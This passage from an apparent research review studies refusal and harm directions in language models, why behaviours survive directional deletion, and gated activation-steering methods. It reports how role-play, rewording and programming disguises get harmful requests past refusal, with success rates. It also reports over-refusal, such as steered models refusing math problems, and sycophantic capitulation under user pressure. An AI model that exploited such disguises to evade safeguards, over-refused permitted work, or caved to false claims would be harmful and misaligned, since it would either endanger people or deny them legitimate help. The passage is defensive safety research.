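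Different models may also base refusal on different information. Reblitz-Richardson swapped the part of the activations in a moral-content subspace between paired requests. In OLMo-3-7B, widening the subspace from 3 to 16 directions raised the swap's effect on moral judgements from 46% to 66% of the effect of a full swap, while its effect on refusal stayed near 25%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects were 79% on judgements and 85% on refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow harm signal and Llama's on broader moral content. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and a 95% interval for the difference between the effects on judgement and refusal includes zero.

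Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were closely aligned in the middle layers and diverged most in the late ones. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This finding and Joad and colleagues' results suggest that several category-specific harm signals could contribute to a largely shared refusal signal.

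If harm has its own direction, a fixed linear edit can do more than push every request towards refusal. In the example with four requests, let v be a harm direction perpendicular to r, with h·v equal to 1 for the harmful requests and 0 for the harmless ones. The edit

h′ = h + 4(h·v − 0.5)r

changes the refusal scores from 7, 4, 6 and 1 to 9, 6, 4 and −1, and the model now handles all four correctly. This is still a global linear edit, but it works only if the harm signal is accurate and is available where the edit acts.

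### Different failures behind the same harmful answer

When a model complies with a harmful request, it has often detected the harm. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied models that vary how much computation they use for each token, with a probe partway through the network to score prompts for danger. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored as dangerous at that stage but still led to a harmful answer. For these prompts, the failure occurs between detecting the harm and refusing. In other cases, the model never detects the harm.

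Chua and colleagues found both kinds of failure when they measured the two signals in prompts that had successfully got round a model's safeguards.

| How the request is disguised | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| As a programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

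The harm signal often appeared only after the model had started writing the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to complying. The rewording result is harder to explain, since the refusal signal was present and the model complied anyway. Their refusal direction evidently doesn't capture everything that determines whether a model refuses.

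They then trained models to activate the two directions together on harmful inputs, both in the prompt and during the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the success rate of a rewording attack from 47% to 6%, but the programming disguise's success rate fell only from 35% to 29%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates fell from 75% to 14% for rewording and from 42% to 34% for the programming disguise. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 11% to 4% in Llama and from 9% to 3% in Qwen. The researchers explain that the training can strengthen a harm signal but can't create one, and that the signal is weak under the programming disguise.

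Fine-tuning can also make models accept harmful instructions with little effect on their internal representation of harmfulness, as Zhao and colleagues found. A detector based on that representation could therefore keep working after refusal has failed. They report that their detector was 75% accurate on requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

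Refusal rates don't show whether a model that complies with harmful requests failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and complied anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these two failures need different remedies. Developers can repair how the model uses the harm signal if that signal is intact, but they need more or better safety data if it has degraded.

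## Why a behaviour can persist after its direction is removed

Deleting the direction for giving in to a challenge left about three quarters of the flips in Qwen2.5-7B, and deleting a strong refusal direction in Gemma left more than half of its refusals in the non-safety categories. The remaining flips and refusals may depend on other directions that vary with the input. But a behaviour can also persist for reasons that apply to every input. Researchers may have estimated the direction badly, or other directions may carry the same signal. Later layers may rebuild the signal, or normally inactive components may produce the behaviour instead. The direction may also reflect the behaviour without causing it.

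### A badly estimated direction

If the estimated direction is at an angle θ to the one the model uses, projecting it out leaves sin²θ of the signal along the true direction, which is a quarter at 30° and three quarters at 60°. A better estimate should remove more of the behaviour, as the corrected refusal direction did in Gemma-2.

Different methods for finding a behaviour's direction can give very different results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares three refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B, one from a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder and one found by directly optimising the edit's effect. They were 50° to 81° apart, so at most one of them can lie within 25° of any single true direction. Yet adding any of them turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like refusals. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that a direction is accurate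 enough for deleting it to remove the behaviour.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checked for sampling error by estimating a direction from each half of the data, and the two directions were substantially the same. Deleting the direction at all 80 layers stopped most cases of the behaviour, in which replies derail, but 9 cases remained in one half and 5 in the other. Deleting a random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 replies in one half and 44 in the other, but the behaviour persisted. Sampling error therefore probably doesn't explain the remaining cases, though both halves could share a bias, such as an unrelated feature that usually accompanies the behaviour.

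### Other directions with the same signal

Suppose the inputs that cause a failure shift an activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the next layer produces the failure if either coordinate exceeds 0.5. A probe that uses only the first coordinate detects the failure perfectly, but deleting its direction leaves (0, 1), which still triggers the failure. A new probe trained after the deletion would find the signal in the second coordinate. Deleting both coordinates stops the failure. Deleting the difference in means, (1, 1)/√2, also works, but only because the two coordinates always move together.

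*Refit the Probe* (2026) concludes that deleting a probe's direction doesn't remove the signal the probe detected. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may still rely on that signal and be getting it from elsewhere in the activation. When the researchers erased the whole subspace carrying the signal, no linear probe they fitted could recover it, and they found that the models did rely on it. Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where to edit, because in every pretrained model they tested, the layer where the probe worked best was not the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage.

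Different ways of reading activations can also find different directions. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares a harm signal at the last token with one computed from maximum values across tokens. Deleting the last-token direction lowered the AUROC of last-token detection by 0.28 on average but left the other signal essentially intact. But the maximum can come from earlier tokens, so the surviving signal may be at those tokens rather than along another direction of the same activation.

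Weights show a similar redundancy. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to list the 1% of weights that seemed most important for refusal. The two lists shared only 3% to 6% of their combined weights, yet edits based on either list made all four models refuse. Different weights can write along the same direction, so this doesn't prove that refusal has several directions. In Qwen3, the important weights also seemed to depend on the type of request. The lists for hate and crime overlapped by 45% and those for medical and legal requests by 29%, but lists from different pairs overlapped by at most 13%.

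Redundancy could also explain why deleting a sycophancy mode's directions at one layer had so little effect.

### Later layers that rebuild the signal

Projecting out a direction at one layer removes the signal only at that point in the residual stream. Later layers may compute it again from the rest of the activation, or from earlier tokens that the edit didn't cover. If this happens, the signal should fall at the edited layer and rise afterwards, and projecting at every layer should weaken the behaviour more than projecting at one.

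*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports such a recovery in Pythia-70M, a very small model, using seven text sequences it had memorised. Deleting a probe's direction at layer 4 lowered the memorisation signal there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the signal partly recovered by layer 6. The model still recited the text, and the typical probability of each memorised token fell by only 5% to 11%.

Permanent edits to only some of the matrices that write to the stream, such as the six-matrix edits in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, leave the same gap.

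Even without an edit, a layer can cancel part of what the previous layer added to the stream. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers tended to do this in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between adjacent layers' contributions. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution, the next layer stopped opposing it and, especially early in the network, added something similar instead. The next layer may be rebuilding what was removed, but the researchers caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state it never normally reaches.

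Their analysis of individual directions suggests a simpler reason why some deletions have no effect. If an edit changes a layer's input by Δ along one of these directions, the layer adds roughly λΔ, so the total change is (1 + λ)Δ. For many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, λ was close to −1, which makes the total change about zero. The next layer would then have erased the component anyway, so deleting it first makes no difference, even though the model rebuilds nothing.

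### Dormant components that take over

A component can also do little in the unedited model and become active only when another fails. Researchers first described such backups in GPT-2 Small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then studied them in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with the output that layer produced on other prompts.

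In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the most likely token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability), also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. One earlier theory was that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

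In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text and measured how much the later layers compensated. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found this self-repair in many models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. The neurons responsible also varied. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

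Perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before the model produces its output. If removing a component shortens the stream from 10 units to 9, normalisation enlarges everything that remains by a ninth. Projection can shorten the stream but never lengthen it, so it can have the same effect. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other kinds of self-repair may also be side effects of putting the model in an unnatural state, rather than backups learned for that purpose during training.

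These experiments removed layers and heads rather than directions, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether self-repair also happens among features. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found features that support refusal but can be inactive because other features suppress them. A probe or difference in means can easily miss an inactive feature, so such a feature could take over after the direction is projected out, but the finding doesn't show that this happens.

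The behaviour may also return in another form. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that deleting refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B often turned formal refusals into softer deflections rather than compliance. Counting only formal refusals would overstate the effect of the edit.

### Error correction

Models also damp some disturbances to their activations. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) finds that when researchers add a vector to the residual stream, the disturbance along that vector's direction decays exponentially over later layers. Superposition may explain this. When features overlap, each active feature produces small false signals along others, so a model that computes with them needs to suppress this noise while still responding to real features.

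Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated an early-layer activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, until the activation near the end of the model changed substantially. They then rotated it towards mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the push along each direction, as a fraction of the push it needs alone. The points where the change set in closely fitted the curve

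xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If the model's response depends only on the overall size of the push, p is 2. A p above 2 means the model responds less to a mixture of the two directions than to either direction alone.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Difference in means for a concept | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
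| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

Differences in means also gave values of p above 2 in five other models. The effect is modest, since at p = 2.42 a push split evenly between two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 6% larger than a push along one of them to have the same impact. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that the model's resistance to small pushes could be general robustness rather than error correction.

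The experiment measured sensitivity to disturbances and did not test whether a model restores a direction that an edit has deleted. It suggests that models respond most strongly to changes along real features, so this kind of error correction would weaken an edit that misses the feature's direction more than one that matches it.

A model can also recover through the text it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics. In 3.8% of replies, it broke off, started again and gave a better answer while the steering was still on. An unsteered model also corrected itself when the researchers gave it an off-topic beginning, so the effect probably comes largely from reading the text. These experiments added vectors, but written text could also carry information past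 a projection.

### A readout and not a cause

A probe may detect a consequence of the behaviour, or a by-product of its cause, that later layers don't use. Deleting the probe's direction should then lower the signal without changing the behaviour, even if the edit covers every layer. The best example is Aamir and Bin Adil's direction for giving in to a challenge in Llama-3.1-8B, because deleting it had no measurable effect. Pythia-70M's continued recitation also fits this explanation, though the deletion was incomplete.

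A direction may also have a narrower effect than its name suggests. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, forcing Qwen3-1.7B to start its reply with a typical refusal phrase, without editing its activations, produced full refusals about a third of the time, the same rate as pushing along the refusal directions. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. These directions seem to control how a reply opens rather than whether the model knows the answer.

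### Early commitment to a false answer

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that linear edits fail because a model commits to a false answer almost immediately. In preliminary experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Akarlar found a direction that detected hallucination with about 80% accuracy. Projecting it out during generation didn't prevent hallucination, and the signal returned in later layers "within 2–3 steps". Akarlar gives no further figures for this observation, so it is weak evidence that the model rebuilds the signal after it is removed.

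The main experiment used 61 prompts and sampled 20 completions of each. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw and sometimes with Yangon, the former capital. Because the prompt was the same each time, only the random choice of tokens could make the completions differ.

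Akarlar then took eight of these prompts and copied one layer's activation from a false run into a correct one, or the reverse, just after the first generated token. Each layer had 24 trials in each direction.

| Activation copied | Result | Best layer (95% interval) | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a false run into a correct one | Answer becomes false | 87.5% (69.0–95.7) | 68.5% |
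| From a correct run into a false one | Answer becomes correct | 33.3% (17.9–53.3) | 16.0% |

Without a patch, new samples were correct 10.4% of the time. Patching in a correct activation from a different prompt gave 12.5%. The difference between 33.3% and 10.4% has a p-value of 0.025, not corrected for testing 28 layers.

Akarlar interprets the asymmetry as an attractor, a region of activation space that is easy to enter and hard to leave. On this account, projection moves the activation, but not across the region's curved boundary. A simpler explanation is that the model usually gets these prompts wrong, so any disturbance that makes it generate its answer again would corrupt correct runs more often than it repairs false ones. The 10.4% baseline is a rate of correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often a patch would corrupt a run by chance. Copying activations between two correct runs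 would measure this, but Akarlar reports no such test.

The measurements are also noisy. The same single-step patch at layer 20 corrected 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% or 33.3% of false runs in different parts of the study, and corrupted 87.5% of correct runs in one part but 58.3% in another. Akarlar concludes that correction needs sustained intervention because patching four steps in a row raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, but a single-step patch also reached 33.3% in another part of the study.

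A probe on the prompt's activations, taken before the model wrote anything, predicted each prompt's hallucination rate with a correlation of 0.78. Within the three largest categories of prompt, however, the correlations were −0.05, −0.20 and 0.45, none of them statistically significant, so the probe was mostly detecting the kind of question. The risk of hallucination therefore varies with the input, but this doesn't show that each kind of question has its own hallucination direction.

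### Telling the explanations apart

Four tests, run in order, can separate most of these explanations:

1. Project out the direction at one layer, then train a new probe on the edited activations at the same layer and tokens. Test it on held-out examples.
2. Measure the signal at each later layer, both along the original direction and with newly trained probes.
3. Repeat the projection at every layer and token, with a random direction as a control.
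4. Compare the results across contexts.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the first three tests.

| Explanation | New probe at the edited layer | Later layers | Projection at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly estimated direction | Finds the signal | Signal remains | Behaviour survives until the estimate improves |
| Other directions carry the signal | Finds the signal | Signal remains | Behaviour survives until the edit covers the whole subspace |
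| Later layers rebuild it | Finds little | Signal returns | Behaviour weakens |
| Dormant components take over | Finds little | New signal may appear along other directions | Behaviour survives |
| Readout | Finds little | Signal stays low | Behaviour survives |

Poor estimation and redundancy look alike at first, but researchers can separate them by estimating the direction again from more varied data and checking whether deleting one direction is now enough. A nonlinear code can be mistaken for a readout, so researchers should train a small neural network as well as a linear probe. To identify a takeover, they can look for components that become more active after the edit and disable those too.

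None of the first three tests shows whether the failure depends on the input. Suppose that either of two directions, r₁ or r₂, is enough to cause a failure. In a redundant model, both are active in every failure, whereas in an input-dependent model, r₁ is active when the model invents a birthday and r₂ when it miscounts letters.

| Directions deleted | Redundant model | Input-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
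| r₁ | Both failures remain | Only miscounted letters remain |
| r₂ | Both failures remain | Only invented birthdays remain |
| r₁ and r₂ | Both failures stop | Both failures stop |

The redundant failure is harder to stop by deleting one direction, but it is the same for all inputs. A stronger test is to find as many directions as possible using only birthday prompts, delete them all, and then test the model on letter counts. If both failures stop, they share a redundant subspace. If the model still miscounts letters and a new probe finds the signal for miscounting along a different direction, the failure depends on the input. A fixed edit can still work in that case if a few directions cover every context, as they do here.

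By this standard, the self-repair results are ambiguous. Different neurons compensated on different prompts, but they may all have written along the same direction. Gemma's refusals are closer to the input-dependent pattern, because deleting a direction estimated from mixed data affected the safety and content categories far more than the others.

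## Edits that switch on or change strength with the input

Even an edit along exactly the right direction can do damage on inputs where the model wasn't going to fail. A gated edit keeps the direction fixed, but decides for each input whether to apply it and how strongly:

h′ = h + g(x)·α·r

The gate g(x) is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that depends on the input x. If g is always 1, the edit is ordinary steering. Letting g vary with the input allows the edit to delete a feature in one context and keep it in another, which no fixed affine edit can do when the feature and the context vary independently. Most gates use a probe on the model's own activations, so they add little computation.

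### How a gate's errors turn into failures and side effects

Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful. The unedited model complies with 40 of the harmful ones and answers all 900 harmless ones. Adding αr makes it refuse all 1,000.

| Edit | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
| Always on | 0 | 900 |
| Gate that opens for 90% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests | 4 | 45 |
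| Gate that opens for 80% of harmful and 1% of harmless requests | 8 | 9 |

Harmful requests that the gate misses remain failures, and its false alarms become over-refusals. The first gate is wrong about only 5% of harmless requests, but it causes 45 new errors while preventing 36, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. The second gate lets through four more failures but causes 36 fewer over-refusals.

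The table assumes that the gate is equally likely to miss any harmful request. But if the gate reads the same harm signal the model uses to refuse, it may miss mainly requests the model already answers. If all ten of the first gate's misses were among those 40, ten failures would remain instead of four.

### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a gated edit called CAST, which several later methods use as a baseline. It has two vectors. Adding the behaviour vector v makes the model refuse, while the condition vector c helps to identify the prompts it should refuse. The edit is

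h′ = h + f(s)·α·v

where s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c. This equals the cosine similarity between h and c without its sign. The function f is 1 if s falls on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. In practice, the researchers also apply tanh, a function that compresses large values, to the projection.

To find c, they combined 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless instructions and took the direction along which the centred activations varied most. They then searched for the layer, threshold and comparison (above or below) that best separated the two groups. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the edit switches on if s is below 0.048 at layer 7. CAST checks this condition only once, when the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets it, CAST adds v at every later step.

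The table shows the percentage of 450 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: no edit | Harmful: always on | Harmful: gated | Harmless: no edit | Harmless: always on | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
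| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

With the gate, every model's refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed within 7 percentage points of the unedited rate. In six of the seven models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts was 7 to 16 points lower than with constant steering.

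The test was fairly easy for the gate. Its harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, rather than questions that only sound dangerous. The harmful training prompts were variations on prompts from Sorry-Bench, which also supplied the harmful test prompts. The always-on edit was also strong enough to make most models refuse nearly everything, and a milder fixed edit would have been harder to beat.

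A gate can misclassify unfamiliar inputs. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that every model tested with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of these problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. A gate's false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless prompt may therefore poorly predict its rate on another.

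### Setting the strength from a predicted error

CAST decides only whether to steer, and someone still has to choose α by hand. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, calculate the strength from the activation. Their method, MERA, trains a linear probe w to predict the model's error, then makes the smallest change that lowers the prediction to a target t:

- if w·h ≤ t, then h′ = h;
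- if w·h > t, then h′ = h − [(w·h − t)/‖w‖²]w.

For example, let w = (0.06, 0.08) and t = 0.2. The activation (5, 5) has a predicted error of 0.7, so MERA subtracts (3, 4). This leaves (2, 1), whose predicted error is exactly 0.2. MERA doesn't change an activation with a predicted error of 0.1. MERA differs from a global linear edit only in its condition, because applying the second rule to every activation would be a global linear edit.

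Hedström and colleagues try ten targets on a separate calibration set and keep the one that raises accuracy most. The gain must exceed a margin that shrinks as the set grows. With their settings, the margin for 500 examples would be almost 9 percentage points. If no target passes, they leave the model unedited.

They tested six small models on five classification tasks, reading each model's answer in two ways, which gave 60 comparisons. MERA improved accuracy in 24, made no difference in 34 and lowered it slightly in two. MMLU exam questions made up 24 of the 60 comparisons, and MERA improved accuracy in only three of those. On yes-or-no questions, MERA removed up to 53% of a model's errors, while adding the same probe's direction at a fixed strength never removed more than 1%. But they did not tune that strength, so the fixed edit may have been too weak.

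A cautious rule can also miss improvements. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, a fixed edit along a different probe's direction removed 88% of errors in spam detection under one way of reading the answer, but reduced accuracy to zero under the other. Applying MERA's rule to that direction left accuracy unchanged under both readings, which avoided the collapse but also lost the improvement. MERA also needs labelled examples and a calibration run for each task.

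### Changing the strength at every token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the choice of edit from the decision about when to use it. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic-regression probe at each layer to distinguish text with the unwanted behaviour from neutral text. At every token, the probe's estimated probability g(h) determines how to mix the original activation with its edited version T(h):

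h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

If T(h) = h + αr, this simplifies to h + g(h)αr. If the probe has learned nothing, it outputs about 0.5 for every token, and DSAS becomes a fixed edit at half strength.

The researchers added this gate to three global linear edits meant to reduce toxic text. CAA adds a difference in means, ITI shifts activations along a probe's direction, and LinEAS scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. They trained the gate on just 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. For each method, they report the lowest toxicity reached without raising perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table gives toxicity in percent.

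| Edit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA, fixed | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI, fixed | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS, fixed | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |

The gate helped in all nine comparisons with a fixed edit. At the same nominal strength, the gated edit reduces toxicity slightly less, but it does so little damage elsewhere that the researchers can increase the strength. Deciding at every token wasn't always better than deciding once per prompt, since CAST beat two of the three DSAS combinations on Qwen2.5-7B.

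An experiment that steered a model away from bananas shows damage that a gate can prevent. The prompt was the opening of a story about an old man in a forest and didn't mention bananas. Under the fixed CAA edit, the model continued with text about a programming class. With the gate and twice the nominal strength, it continued the story.

The gate adds only 2d + 2 arithmetic operations for an activation with d entries, far fewer than a transformer layer performs. The main additional requirement is a set of neutral examples.

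### Gates on single entries

When a DSAS gate opens, the edit shifts every entry of the activation, including those that carry no information about toxicity or already have a typical non-toxic value. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two gates for each entry:

1. A static gate keeps an entry only if its values separate the unwanted behaviour from the desired one. With 700 examples of each, its AUROC must lie outside roughly 0.39 to 0.61.
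2. A dynamic gate opens at a given token only if the entry's current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour. To calculate this, the researchers fit a normal distribution to the entry's values for each behaviour.

The edit becomes

h′ = h + α·g(h)·(m ⊙ v)

where g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, v is the steering vector, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The mask m has a 1 for each entry that passes both gates and a 0 for the rest. If an entry averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with equal spread, its dynamic gate opens above 1. With v = (−2, −3) and only the first entry open, the shift is proportional to (−2, 0). The direction of the edit therefore changes with the input, although every version comes from the same vector.

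The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, but the MMLU score here is the average probability the model gives the right answer.

| Edit | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 |

The dynamic gate accounts for most of the improvement. Adding only this gate to DSAS lowered Gemma-3's toxicity to 1.26%, compared with 2.06% when only the static gate was added. The full method also raised perplexity more than DSAS alone, to 16.54 compared with 15.76. Both were within the permitted limits, so part of the full method's lead may reflect which edit strengths happened to fit them. Fereidouni and colleagues also varied the strength of a fixed edit, which gave higher perplexity than DSAS at matched toxicity.

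GAPS needs no training beyond what the underlying gate requires. It stores six numbers per activation entry and does a fixed number of operations on each, so its memory and compute grow in proportion to the activation's length. Its success is somewhat surprising, because the residual stream has no preferred axes in principle, and a model need not represent toxicity in single entries.

### Wrong answers and medical sycophancy

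*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) provides the clearest comparison for factual errors. It tested three models on 4,000 PopQA questions, using an edit that pushed activations towards "unknown" so that the model would abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. The paper compared a gated edit with an ungated one tuned to lose the same share of correct answers. The table gives the increase in abstentions, in percentage points, on questions where the model was wrong and uncertain.

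| Model | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen | 12 | 25 |
| Gemma | 15 | 17 |

The gate made a large difference only in Qwen. At a higher strength, the ungated edit raised abstentions by 18 to 44 points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors. Adding a gate to the same edit can't fix this, because the edit has little effect on confident errors even when it is always on.

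Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, use separate gates and directions for the two failures:

h′ = h + α_H·g_H(x)·d_H + α_S·g_S(x)·d_S

One gate detects false claims in the user's latest message and the other detects pressure to agree. The edit acts on selected attention heads and fades after the first few tokens of the reply. On held-out messages, the false-claim gate had an AUROC of 0.744 in MedGemma-1.5-4B and 0.807 in Gemma-3-12B, while the pressure gate had an AUROC of 0.942 in MedGemma-1.5-4B and 0.841 in Gemma-3-12B.

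The researchers built 600 conversations for each model from 200 patient records. In each conversation, the model answered a question about a record, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer in four increasingly forceful messages, for example by claiming that a doctor had verified it. Steering counted as a rescue if the model kept its correct answer longer than it did without steering, and as harm if it gave in sooner.

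| Model | Rescued | Harmed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 551 | 12 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 487 | 48 | 65 |

On normal questions, the hallucination gate opened about 4% of the time and the sycophancy gate about 2%, and the meaning of the answers barely changed. The gates were much less selective when a user had good reason to object. When the researchers planted a wrong answer in the conversation and asked the model to check the record again, MedGemma's hallucination gate opened almost fully, averaging 0.993 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, MedGemma rejected information that was in the record in only two of 100 cases, and Gemma did so in none. Steering made MedGemma 1.85 times slower and Gemma 1.03 times slower.

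These comparisons are with unsteered models, so they show that the whole method works but not how much the gates contribute. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives a reason to expect that gates matter in medicine. In that study, applying a single steering vector to every medical question lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points and damaged at least twice as many answers as it corrected. But the study used a different task and applied the edit in a different place.

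### Refusing unsafe images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, took a refusal direction r from text prompts and used it in models that also accept images and video. They began with an ungated global linear edit, h′ = h + α(h·r)r, which amplifies the component along r, whereas projection would delete it. At most layers, the edit made models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, but at one layer of Gemma 3 it also made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images.

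The cause was that image activations pointed along the refusal direction whether or not the image was safe, so the researchers subtract μ, the average activation for plain images of random colours. Suppose a safe image's activation extends 7 units along r, an unsafe one's 9, and the coloured images' 8 on average. Subtracting μ puts the safe image at −1 and the unsafe one at +1. Their method, MARS, then steers only activations with a positive value along r.

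The step length is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text prompts and one for refused ones. The size of the positive value cancels out of the formula, so the value affects whether MARS steers but not how far. The method needs no unsafe images, no extra training and no additional model runs per input. In Qwen3-VL, it raised refusal by 59.4% on a video jailbreak test.

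The gate may not account for all of that gain, because MARS also changes the centring, the strength and the choice of layer. Centring can be done without a gate, as in the edit h′ = h + α((h − μ)·r)r, which is still global and linear but would push the unsafe image in the example towards refusal and the safe one towards acceptance.

### What a useful gate implies about the failure

An unneeded edit can do harm even if its direction is unrelated to the task. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in edits to attention queries. An attention head scores each earlier token by the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key, and gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. Adding a direction r with strength λ to the query changes a token's score in proportion to λ(r·k), where k is the token's key. Tokens whose keys align with r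 then gain attention whether or not they are relevant.

In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, and steering often moved attention away from them. Luo and colleagues deleted the parts of the steering vector that caused this shift. Even without a gate, the new vector kept over 95% of the steering effect and did five to seven times less damage to other tasks. A gate may therefore be compensating for a poorly chosen fixed vector.

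When a gate does help, the fixed edit was harmful or needless on some inputs, but the failure may still have only one direction. Suppose every hallucination depends on a single direction r, which the model also uses to write poetry. Deleting r on every input stops the hallucinations but spoils the poems, and a gate that opens only for factual questions avoids that damage. If invented birthdays and miscounted letters instead depend on different directions, an edit for birthdays won't fix the miscounted letters, even with a perfect gate.

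Researchers can tell these cases apart by checking whether the gate was open for each remaining failure. If it was closed, the gate missed the case, and if it was open, the edit was too weak or had the wrong direction. CAST's results allow a rough version of this check. Hermes 2 Pro failed to refuse 2.0% of harmful prompts under constant steering and 16.7% with the gate, so most of the remaining failures came from the gate. Danube 3 failed to refuse 22.9% and 30.2%, so most of its remaining failures came from the edit itself. Those failures could depend on other directions, but a stronger push along the same vector might also stop them.

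## Edits that choose a direction or a nonlinear transformation for each input

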